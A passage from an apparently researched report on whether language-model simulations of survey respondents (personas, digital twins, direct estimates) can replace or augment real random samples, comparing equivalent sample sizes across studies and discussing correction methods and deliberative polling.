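A better way of combining ratings can also reduce the number of people needed. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand use a scale from −5 to +5 to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. The researchers tried to predict the distribution of answers among 19 of the workers from the answers of up to 18 others.

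In their simple method, the researchers moved the shares observed in the small group towards the typical distribution across all questions. In the more elaborate method, they trained a neural network on questions that both groups had answered. They created coarser scales by merging points on the original scale.

| Scale | People the network needed to match an average of 18 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
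| 2 points | 17 | 6% |
| 5 points | 10 | 44% |
| 11 points | 8 | 54% |

The network gains from finer scales because it can learn each person's scoring habits. To estimate how many people would give a score of 2 or less, the simple method uses only whether each answer is above 2, while the network also uses the exact scores. If someone who is usually harsh gives a 3, most other people will probably give higher scores. Answers on a two-point scale provide little of this information.

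This is the best evidence here against simply averaging a small panel's answers. Many developers already collect ratings on scales of several points but reduce them to "better" or "worse" before training. On measures closer to those used in RLHF, Kagrecha and colleagues found smaller but still useful reductions of 29 per cent with a five-point scale and 36 per cent with an eleven-point scale. They did not train a language model on the results, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

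Training the network also takes extra data. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of 10,000 questions with 20 ratings each, or 200,000 ratings in all. With the network, 14 ratings per question plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training questions would come to 160,000, a saving of 20 per cent instead of 29.

The method also doesn't remove selection bias, because the 19 people whose answers it predicted came from the same pool of crowdworkers as everyone else. It needs the same people to answer every question, since a network can't learn someone's habits from a single answer. It therefore suits a standing panel of a few dozen randomly selected people better than a feedback button that millions of people each press once.

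## How many real people is a simulated public worth?

Recruiting a panel of even a few dozen people takes money, and collecting their answers takes days. A simulated public avoids the expense and the delay because a language model supplies every answer. Analysts build simulated publics in three main ways.

The first method uses demographic personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people in the same proportions as the real population. The model answers a survey as each of them. The second method uses digital twins. Each twin copies one real person, so its description may include hundreds of that person's earlier answers. In the third method, the analyst describes a population and asks the model what percentage of it would choose each option.

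### Why personas agree too much

Asking a model what percentage of a group would give each answer usually works better than having it simulate people one by one. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They used 84 policy questions and divided the public into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For every question and group, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered 20 times as a member of the group. It also estimated the group's percentages directly, in a single query. The direct estimate was closer to the real answers in 77 per cent of cases.

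The main measure of error runs from 0 to 1 and, on a yes/no question, is the error in the estimated share who say yes. For direct estimates it averaged 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 11 points. If a group splits 60/40, such an estimate is about as accurate as a random sample of 19 members, and if it splits 90/10, about seven. The personas' error averaged about 0.20, so on a 60/40 question they were as accurate as a random sample of six people at most. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the survey's results were published before the model's training data ended.

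Personas do badly because a model that has to give one answer tends to give the most likely one every time. If 60 per cent of a group would say yes, 20 similar personas may well all say yes. That 40-point error makes the simulated group worth less than two real people. In many of Gong and colleagues' tests, all 20 answers were identical. Direct estimates, by contrast, made groups look slightly too divided, so personas sometimes did better on groups that were nearly unanimous.

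Prolific, which sells access to human participants and so has a commercial interest in synthetic ones failing, found a similar pattern. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating 996 Americans from their demographics produced roughly three times the error of a single direct estimate. A random sample's error triples when its size is cut to a ninth. Adding interview transcripts restored some of the missing variety, but not enough to beat the direct estimate. Having each persona give probabilities instead of one answer helped more, cutting the error by 35 to 48 per cent.

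### Counting people by coverage

The coverage method of Huang and colleagues gives a number of people for any model and prompt. As their earlier example showed, too many synthetic answers produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong figure. Too few produce one that is too wide to be useful, so they look for the largest safe number:

1. Collect questions that real people have already answered and that resemble the new ones.
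2. Have the model answer each question many times, as people with randomly drawn profiles.
3. For each question, build a 95 per cent confidence interval from the first k synthetic answers, but make it as wide as if there were only half as many.
4. Count how often the interval misses the real people's average.
5. Find the largest k at which no more than 2.5 per cent of the intervals miss, and at which the same is true of every smaller k.
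6. Halve that number, to undo the adjustment in step 3. The result is the number of people the model is worth.

The limit is 2.5 per cent rather than 5 because the real average also comes from a sample. This sample average is about equally likely to fall above or below the true figure, so an interval that misses the true figure will still contain the sample average up to half the time.

Huang and colleagues explain why the result counts people by comparing the model to a call centre staffed by a fixed number of real people. Every query goes to one of them at random. A caller who rings a million times will learn exactly what those people think, but nothing about anyone else. If the model behaves like a call centre with 50 people, the method should give a number of about 50 or more.

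The study covered eight models from 2022 to 2025 and two topics. On 385 questions about American social and political opinion, GPT-4o ranked first and was worth about 58 people. DeepSeek-V3 came second, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the eight, came third, ahead of GPT-5 mini. On 412 school mathematics questions, which the models had to answer as pupils aged 11 to 14 would, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer, perhaps because models imitating children still make fewer mistakes than real children do.

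The coverage measure depends on how bad the model's worst few per cent of answers are, while the equivalent sample size depends on the squared error of all its answers, so the two can differ greatly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 40 per cent of the public would say yes to each. The model is exactly right on 98 and estimates 60 per cent on the other two. Only 2 per cent of its intervals can miss, so the coverage measure sets no limit on its worth, but by squared error it is worth 300 people. If it makes the same mistake on a third question, its worth falls to about 23 people by coverage and 200 by squared error. If it makes the mistake on all 100, it is still worth about 23 by coverage, but only six by squared error.

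The number of people also depends on the type of interval. Huang and colleagues used a cautious type that remains valid in very small samples. By their formula, GPT-4o's interval extended at least 0.36 either way on an opinion scale from −1 to 1, whereas an ordinary 95 per cent interval from 58 real people would extend 0.26 at most. GPT-4o was therefore probably much less accurate than a random sample of 58. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the coverage formula based on ordinary intervals to 16 newer models. This version typically gave little more than half as many people as squared error did, but ranked the models in much the same order.

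### What current models are worth

Bang and colleagues' own results use squared error, so their figures are equivalent sample sizes, extended to questions with several options. None of the 16 models had web access, and 13 gave percentages directly. The three smallest, including OLMo 3 7B, had to answer as a member of the population, and Bang and colleagues estimated the percentages from the probability the model gave each option, after some rescaling. One set of 961 questions came from older surveys that the models may have seen in training. Another 250 came from polls that began in nine countries on or after 1 October 2026, after all the models had been trained.

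| Source of the estimate | Older surveys | New polls |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage for every option | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, a small open model | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 14 |
| Real answers from another country or population | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |

On a 60/40 question, a simulated public worth 23 people has a typical error of 10 points, and one worth 49 has a typical error of 7 points. On questions like those in the new polls, the best model of late 2026 would therefore have done about as well as the 50 adults in the imagined water survey, at a much lower cost. But a polling company's usual sample of 1,000 would have been far more accurate than any of the models, even with some selection bias.

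Simulating individuals was no better with these models. When the models answered the older questions as 16 separate personas, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 people, and GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 20 people to 16.

The averages hide large differences in accuracy between questions. On half of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as the expected result from a sample of 59 or more people, but the worst tenth of questions produced half of its total squared error. An analyst can't tell beforehand which questions will be the worst ones.

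Consulting a second model doesn't help much either. Combining all 16 models was worth 25 people, hardly more than the best model alone. It would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When Claude Fable 5.2 missed by more than 5 points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so agreement between models is no evidence that they are right.

Bang and colleagues also had 12 models predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of judgement that developers collect for preference training. The models were worth between 5 and 14 human raters. By this measure, a developer who replaced a panel of 145 raters with a simulation would lose most of the information the panel provides.

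### Digital twins

A twin is based on far more information about a person than a persona is. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how much this extra information helps in 19 pre-registered studies, with outcomes and main measures fixed beforehand. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) read each person's answers and predicted their responses in the new studies, which had 164 outcomes. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the prediction and the real answer, as a fraction of the scale.

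| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The long questionnaires barely improved accuracy, but they helped the model tell people apart. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins' answers rank the two people correctly.

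For estimating public opinion, the average answer matters more than any individual's. The twins' average was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate with the error of a random sample of about ten people. This is slightly generous, because 0.35 is an average absolute error and should be compared with a random sample's average absolute error, which is that large with about five people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

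Like personas, the twins were too uniform. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. They also tended to show unrealistically perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, which fits the poor results on school mathematics.

An earlier study of digital twins, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, had much more encouraging results. Its twins, based on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, were 85 per cent as accurate on the General Social Survey as the people themselves were when they answered the same questions again. The study also reported a far higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but measured it across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure by predicting the answers that are popular in general. Peng and colleagues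 measured the correlation across people for each question, which requires a model to predict how one person differs from another.

Data from a randomly sampled Dutch survey panel support the less optimistic view. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built AI "twins" from people's answers before 2023 and used them to predict the same people's later answers. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 predicted 48 per cent of answers correctly. The best twin, which used Gemini 3 Flash and looked up relevant earlier answers, reached 54 per cent. Twins did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on people with unusual patterns of answers.

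A conventional statistical model may simulate survey answers as well as a language model does. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models on an overall score for how well synthetic answers reproduce the properties of real survey data. The best language model scored 0.81, a statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

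### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Simulation works best on questions that pollsters ask often. In a weekly American poll from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 75 people on questions that appeared in more than one week, and 28 on questions that appeared only once. Bang and colleagues' results for the two strongest models show that location matters too.

| Survey | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
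|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States) | 345 | 56 |
| OpinionQA (United States) | 79 | 38 |
| European Social Survey | 45 | 36 |
| Latinobarómetro (Latin America) | 17 | 17 |
| Afrobarometer (Africa) | 17 | 16 |
| New polls, United States | 54 | 44 |
| New polls, other countries | 44 | 27 |

The figure of 345 comes from only 21 questions in a famous public survey, and Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the results. Peng and colleagues also saw signs of memorisation. The twins strongly favoured the default option, as people tend to, in a classic published experiment but not in a new one.

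Verasight, a polling company that sells surveys of real people, reported a similar contrast with older models in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025). The study built personas from 1,500 Verasight respondents. GPT-4o's estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was off by only about 4 points, an error typical of a random sample of about 150 people. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them legal status, GPT-5 was off by 11.3 points, an error typical of a sample of about 20, even though it was also given whether each person had voted and what they thought of Trump's tariffs. The version that did best on voting intention, with an error of less than a point, did worst on Trump's approval. Errors on three questions are partly luck, but they show why a good result on one question is weak evidence of accuracy on the next.

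Special training has not solved this problem. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. Imam founded the company that develops the model commercially. The model starts from a country's overall result and predicts how each group will differ. It was tested on 278 questions that were not in its training data, though nearly all came from survey series that were. On average, it put 4.5 per cent of answers in the wrong category, compared with 5.6 per cent when every group was assumed to match its country. A random sample would have to grow by about half to reduce its error by the same proportion.

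On a separate test of unfamiliar wording, however, Imam's model had an error of 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, both general-purpose models. In the newest surveys, most of which repeated earlier questions, Imam's model also had a larger error (4.6 per cent) than simply taking the national figure and adding the group's previous gap from it (4.1 per cent).

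Predicting what people will do is harder still. Imam used the model to simulate how passengers would react to the closure of a metro line. A standard formula from transport planning implied that 9 per cent would change their behaviour. The model's estimate was 12 per cent when it started from that formula and 45 per cent when it had no starting point. In the second case, its answers hardly depended on the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody can say which figure is closest.

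These results are discouraging for a consultation on a new policy, because pollsters usually haven't asked its questions before. When they have, the last poll is a strong alternative to simulation. For questions that the weekly American poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 people, several times as many as any model without access to it.

### Small groups

Errors are usually larger for parts of the population than for the whole. In Verasight's tests, subgroup errors averaged more than 10 points, even on Trump's approval rating, so the simulation was worth at most about 25 members of each group. Gong and colleagues found larger errors for conservatives but little difference by race or gender. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for richer, better-educated or politically moderate people. But Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or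 household type.

Describing a group's members in more detail doesn't necessarily help. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to write personas based on real people's film reviews and shopping histories. These rarely did better than a prompt giving a single fact, such as the person's age group. Personas based on answers to other questions in the same survey were more accurate and helped most with small groups, but they require a survey of real people.

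Yet random samples are also weakest for small groups. A national sample of 1,000 contains about 20 members of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, and a sample of 50 will probably contain one or none. Bang and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 American groups defined by demographics, ideology, party and past vote. Without any survey results, the models were worth between 6 and 27 members of the group. The best model would therefore do slightly better than the 20 members in the larger sample and much better than the one or none in the smaller.

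This advantage disappears for large groups. The 1,000-person sample would include about 500 women, while the best model was worth 34 people on broad groups such as men and women. Assuming that these groups agree with the country as a whole was worth 179 people, although someone has to survey the country first. Across all 20 groups, the same assumption was worth only 15 people, and giving the best model the national result raised its worth from 27 people to 163.

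American pollsters report on most of these groups every week, so the models had plenty of published results to learn from. Pollsters never report the views of a much smaller group, such as the residents of a valley that might become a reservoir. A simulation of those residents could be worth 27 real people or only two, and the only way to find out is to ask some of them.

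## Does a model improve on the random sample it is given?

Once an analyst has interviewed some of the valley's residents, a model can be useful by adding to that sample instead of replacing it. Even a model that is only as accurate on its own as a random sample of a few people can help, if the sample and the model together are more accurate than the sample alone. The fair baseline is therefore the same sample without the model.

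Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) made this comparison in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers compared policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed them two proposals at a time, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising state-owned companies. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals. A proposal's win rate is the share of its comparisons it won. The researchers treated the 267 volunteers as the whole population and tried to reproduce its win rates from random samples.

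A 5 per cent sample contains about 13 people. The researchers fine-tuned language models on these people's choices and personal details, such as education and political leaning. Each model predicted the choices of about 51 other participants from their details, and the researchers pooled the predictions with the real choices.

The 13 people's choices alone explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding the predictions raised this to about 75 per cent. With a 25 per cent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reprints these results as its first chapter.

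The measure misses some errors. If three proposals have true win rates of 40, 50 and 60 per cent, estimates of 20, 50 and 80 per cent still explain all the variation. The rise to 75 per cent therefore shows that the model helped to put the proposals in order, but not that the estimated win rates were close to the true ones.

### Why the gain fades

A larger sample has less random error for a model to reduce, while the model's own errors remain. Suppose a random sample of n people and a model worth m people both estimate the share who would say yes. If the analyst weights the two estimates in proportion to n and m, the expected squared error of the result is:

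p(1 − p)/(n + m)

The forecast's equivalent sample size is added to the size of the sample the model is given. A forecast equivalent to a sample of 49 people, like Claude Fable 5.2's on the new polls, would nearly double the effective size of a sample of 50, but would add only 5 per cent to a sample of 1,000. In the Brazilian experiment, a larger sample also left fewer of the 267 people to predict.

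This sum holds only on average over many questions. If the model is 10 points too high on one question and gets half the weight, the combined estimate will be about 5 points too high. A sample of 50 is too noisy to reveal such an error reliably.

### Would a simpler model have done as well?

Gudiño and colleagues did not test a conventional statistical model on the win rates, but they tested two simpler methods on individual choices. The first, a "bundle rule", assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The newer language models usually beat it. The second, an older language model called BERT, did no better than a coin flip.

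A stronger baseline could have been a regression that predicts each choice from the topics of the two proposals, the programmes they came from and the person's politics. Thirteen people make about 430 choices, so each proposal appears in only about 13 of them, and its win rate has a typical error of up to 14 points. With so much noise, any method that pools information across similar proposals should help. Some of the rise from 30 to 75 per cent probably did not require a language model, but nobody knows how much.

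Conventional models usually predict survey answers better than language models when they have enough training data. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted 58.3 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 52.1 per cent for the best language model. However, the forest had learned from about 960 people's answers and the language model from none. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) also found that no language model matched conventional models that had the same information about each person.

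Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much training data a conventional model needs to match a language model at predicting how Americans rated their own health. The conventional model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real answers after training on 100 people, and 0.46 after training on 1,000. GPT-5 mini reached 0.44 without any training answers. A language model may therefore have had an advantage with 13 Brazilians. With a thousand, researchers would need to justify using it over a simpler predictor, which is the standard that *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes for all synthetic respondents.

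### Using the sample to correct the model

Pooling lets the model's errors into the result. Prediction-powered inference, also called rectification, uses the random sample to remove them. The analyst needs a model's prediction for everyone in the population, or for a very large file of people that represents it, and real answers from the sample:

corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) in the random sample

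Suppose half the public are graduates, and a model overestimates support for a reservoir by 10 points among both graduates and non-graduates. A random sample of 100 people happens to include 60 graduates.

| | Graduates | Everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model's prediction | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Supporters in the sample | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 64% |

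The average prediction for the 100 people in the sample is 74 per cent, but only 64 per cent of them support the reservoir. The average gap is therefore −10 points. Adding it to the average prediction for everyone gives 70 − 10 = 60 per cent, which is correct. The model alone was 10 points too high, and the sample alone was 4 points too high because it contained too many graduates. (The result is exact only because each group in the sample matched its group in the population. Normally some random error would remain.)

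The random sample removes the bias. If the model's predictions were all 20 points higher, the first term would rise by 20 points and the second would fall by 20. The average prediction in a random sample is expected to equal the average prediction for everyone, so the two cancel and leave the average human answer. But like weighting, the method fails if supporters within each group are more likely to answer the survey.

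Wei and Zhu point out that the formula follows the logic of the difference estimator, a classical tool of survey statistics. In this example, an analyst wouldn't need AI, because post-stratification also gives 60 per cent.

### Why predicting the average is not enough

How much the correction improves precision depends on how well the predictions track individual answers. Let R² be the share of the variation among individual answers that the predictions explain. With well-scaled predictions for a very large number of people:

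equivalent sample size = n/(1 − R²)

In the reservoir example, the variance of one person's answer is 0.24. Subtracting the prediction reduces it to 0.20, so R² is one-sixth and the 100 people give as precise an estimate as 120 would without the prediction. In general, an R² of 10 per cent is equivalent to adding 11 per cent more people to the sample, and an R² of 40 per cent is equivalent to adding 67 per cent more.

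A model can estimate the national figure accurately enough to replace a survey and still not improve a survey's estimate. Suppose the national figure is 60 per cent and the model predicts 60 per cent for every person. The analyst would add 60 at one step and subtract it at the next, which leaves the sample's own average.

Poor predictions can even do harm. If a model answers yes for a random 60 per cent of people on a 60/40 question, subtracting its answers doubles the variance, and a sample of 100 becomes worth 50. Analysts avoid this by multiplying the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1:

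corrected estimate = sample average + weight × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight depends on how closely the predictions correlate with the answers, and the analyst has to estimate that weight from the sample.

Pooling has the effect of adding a roughly fixed number of people to a sample, while correction has the effect of adding a fixed percentage. The table compares a pooled forecast equivalent to 49 people with a correction based on predictions that have a correlation of 0.2 with individual answers, which gives an R² of 4 per cent. That correlation is the average for the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' tests.

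| People in the sample | Worth after pooling | Worth after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | 52 |
| 200 | 249 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 1,049 | 1,042 |
| 5,000 | 5,049 | 5,208 |

With a small sample, avoiding the model's bias means giving up nearly all of its benefit, so pooling is attractive if the model has a good record on similar questions. With a large survey, correction is safer and more precise.

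### What correction has achieved

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested correction on three questions from US surveys, about daily calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four small language models and four ways of generating answers, including personas and fine-tuning. The correction used 100 human answers per question.

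Without correction, the four methods had average errors of 35 to 86 per cent of the true figure. (The paper's summary gives a range of 24 to 86 per cent, which includes the 24 per cent error of a baseline without a language model.) Correction reduced the four methods' average errors to between 3 and 5 per cent.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the 100 people. The largest gain in equivalent sample size was 14 per cent, for one method on the calorie question. The methods' average gains over all three questions ranged from about 1 to 7 per cent. A 14 per cent gain reduces the typical error by only about 6 per cent, so an error of 4 per cent with the model would have been about 4.3 per cent without it. The best weights on the models' predictions were low, averaging between 0.05 and 0.3 on the three questions. When the researchers gave the predictions full weight, the equivalent sample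 size of the 100 people fell to between 57 and 68 on average.

Correcting the national figure doesn't necessarily help every group. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the calorie estimates to match the corrected average, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women.

Wei and Zhu compared language models with conventional ones using the same correction. They used 83 questions from two large US surveys and a census file of more than three million people. Conventional models trained on earlier surveys raised the equivalent sample size by an average of 12 per cent for health questions and 7.5 per cent for opinions. The best language models raised it by less than 3 per cent for both. On the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents, the conventional models added the equivalent of about 270 interviews and the best language model about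 100.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether digital twins do better, using twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They examined 12 experiments that compared people's answers under two conditions. The twins could reduce the number of people needed only if they predicted who would answer above or below the average for their condition.

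Most of them could not. The median correlation was 0.028, which could reduce the number of people needed by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. In a framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people, but the correlation was only 0.003. The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.26, but in that experiment the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

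Wang and colleagues then tested whether the twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90 per cent of its target. This requires an R² above 10 per cent, or a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments met this requirement in any of 500 simulated attempts at the original study sizes.

A second test used questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. Even under favourable assumptions, no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9 per cent. Additional human answers corrected much of the models' average error but could not supply the missing information about individuals. These studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may predict individuals' answers better. However, newer models did not consistently do so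 in Wang and colleagues' comparisons.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher who can afford 1,000 human answers could use them to fine-tune a model, to correct it, or simply to calculate an average. In the simplest design, each answer serves either fine-tuning or correction. A model fits the answers it was trained on unusually well, so using them again would make its errors look too small. (More elaborate designs rotate the answers between the two uses.)

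Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, derive a simple test for whether this is worthwhile. Fine-tuning on s of n answers leaves n − s for correction, so the result is worth (n − s)/(1 − R²) people. This is better than averaging all n answers only if:

R² > s/n

If the researcher uses 200 of the 1,000 answers for fine-tuning, the model has to explain more than 20 per cent of the variation among individuals to improve on the 1,000 answers alone. If the original model explained 4 per cent, correction without fine-tuning would make the sample as informative as one of 1,042 people, and the fine-tuned model would need to explain more than 23 per cent to do better.

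Ye and colleagues' method easily passed this test with wine reviews. Their model predicted a critic's score from the critic's review. The best split of 10,000 scores used about 10 per cent for fine-tuning, and the method needed roughly half as many scores as a simple average to reach the same accuracy. But a review usually makes clear what its author thinks of the wine, whereas it is much harder to tell what someone thinks of a reservoir from their age and education.

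Krsteski and colleagues also divided 1,000 human answers to the calorie question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction, and they recommend using most of the available answers for correction. However, the 14 per cent gain in their main test corresponds to an R² of about 12 per cent. If fine-tuning on 200 answers gave no higher an R², averaging all 1,000 would have been more accurate than the recommended split.

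In a survey with many questions, another option is to ask more people the difficult ones. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that if all questions are equally important and cost the same, the number of people asked each one should be proportional to the square root of the variance left after correction. If this variance is 0.24 for one question and 0.06 for another, and the budget covers 300 answers, the first question should get 200 and the second 100. This reduces the total expected squared error by 10 per cent compared with 150 each.

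They tested the rule on two surveys, using past data to predict which questions would be difficult. Correction alone reduced the squared error by 3.6 per cent in one survey and 1.5 per cent in the other. Adding reallocation increased the reductions to 11.4 and 10.5 per cent. Much of this gain may be available without a language model. Correction removed so little of the variance that the difficult questions must mostly have been those on which people's answers varied most. Survey designers have had a rule for directing interviews to such questions since 1934. The best weight on the model was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in one survey and 40 of the 133 in the other.

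Asking more people is often the simplest choice. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, using them to correct a survey of 1,000 people helps about as much as 42 extra interviews, so the correction is worthwhile only if the predictions and the population file cost less than those interviews. For the 50 adults in the imagined water survey, it would help about as much as two extra interviews.

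## When is a random sample the wrong standard?

Interviewing more people brings an estimate closer to what the public thinks now, but an official may need to know something else. The water commission might have wanted to know what people would think of a new reservoir after hearing the arguments, how much the reservoir would actually cost, or whether flooding a valley would wrong the people who live there. An ordinary random sample doesn't answer these questions directly. Critics also doubt that any sample, however well drawn, has the right to speak for everyone else.

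### Opinions before and after discussion

Most people have spent little time thinking about water policy, but many will still answer a survey question about it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they knew more. The organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then the members answer the same survey again.

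People's answers can change a great deal when they deliberate. When Japan was considering privatising its pension system in 2011, support among participants in a deliberative poll fell from 69 per cent before the discussions to 29 per cent afterwards. If 29 per cent was the true level of considered support, even a perfect survey of opinion before the discussions would have been 40 points out. By the usual formula, that is about as accurate as asking one random participant after the discussions.

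*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, America in One Room, that also had a control group. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing five subjects in groups of about 13, while another 844 answered the same questions but did not attend. On 20 of the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, such as those among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals. The control group hardly changed, so events in the news are unlikely to explain the shifts.

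The table shows the participants' average positions on those 26 proposals, where 0 is the most liberal position and 10 the most conservative.

| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

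Most of the large shifts had faded after ten months, and a comparison with the control group seemed to show that the weekend had no lasting effect on these opinions. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for a consultation, which is meant to find out what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, but a government that follows such a panel should expect many people to disagree with the panel's conclusions later, possibly including some of the panel's members.

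If an aggregator claims to show considered opinion, the natural baseline is a random sample that has deliberated. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used four earlier deliberative polls as this baseline to judge how chatbots influence people. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific. About three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics with one of six language models, and the rest chatted to a model about travel. Of the 65 proposals covered by the topics, those that gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the chatbot discussions. The conversations about travel produced no such pattern.

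Despite this resemblance, deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while talking to a chatbot left it about the same. A correlation between two sets of changes also does not measure their size, so a chatbot could pass this test while moving people much too far or not far enough. Hewitt and colleagues studied persuasion rather than aggregation, but the same problems would arise with a system that predicts considered opinion. Evaluators should compare both the average and the whole spread of answers with the panel's.

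A panel that has deliberated is a less exact standard than an ordinary random sample. It is expensive, so it is often small. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had 202 participants from across the United States in October 2025, which implies a typical error of at least 3.4 points on a question that splits 60/40. Participants also influence one another during discussion, so their answers are no longer independent. If the answers within each group of 13 in Dallas had a correlation of 0.05, the 523 participants there would have been about as informative as 330 independent people.

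Somebody also has to write the briefing and choose the experts. In Dallas, a committee whose members held differing views checked the materials for balance. Another committee might have produced a different briefing, and so a different considered opinion, and no formula gives the size of this error in advance.

These difficulties make the comparison less precise, but it is still needed. The objection justifies a different sample only when an aggregator claims to show what people would think after discussion. An ordinary random sample is still the right baseline for a system that reports what people think now.

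### Questions with right answers

The cost of a reservoir is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows it yet. An aggregator that perfectly reproduced the public's guesses would not help an engineer if those guesses were wrong. But crowds can be surprisingly accurate. The statistician Francis Galton found that when about 800 people at a county fair guessed the weight of an ox, their median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1 per cent of the true weight.

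*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) tested how general this effect is. On Mechanical Turk, 1,707 people gave about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 domains, from the populations of countries to the prices of products. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice ones.

| Crowd's average rank among its members | Numerical | Multiple choice |
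|---|---|---|
| On a single question | Above 66% | Above 60% |
| Over the 20 questions in a domain | Above 86% | Above 87% |

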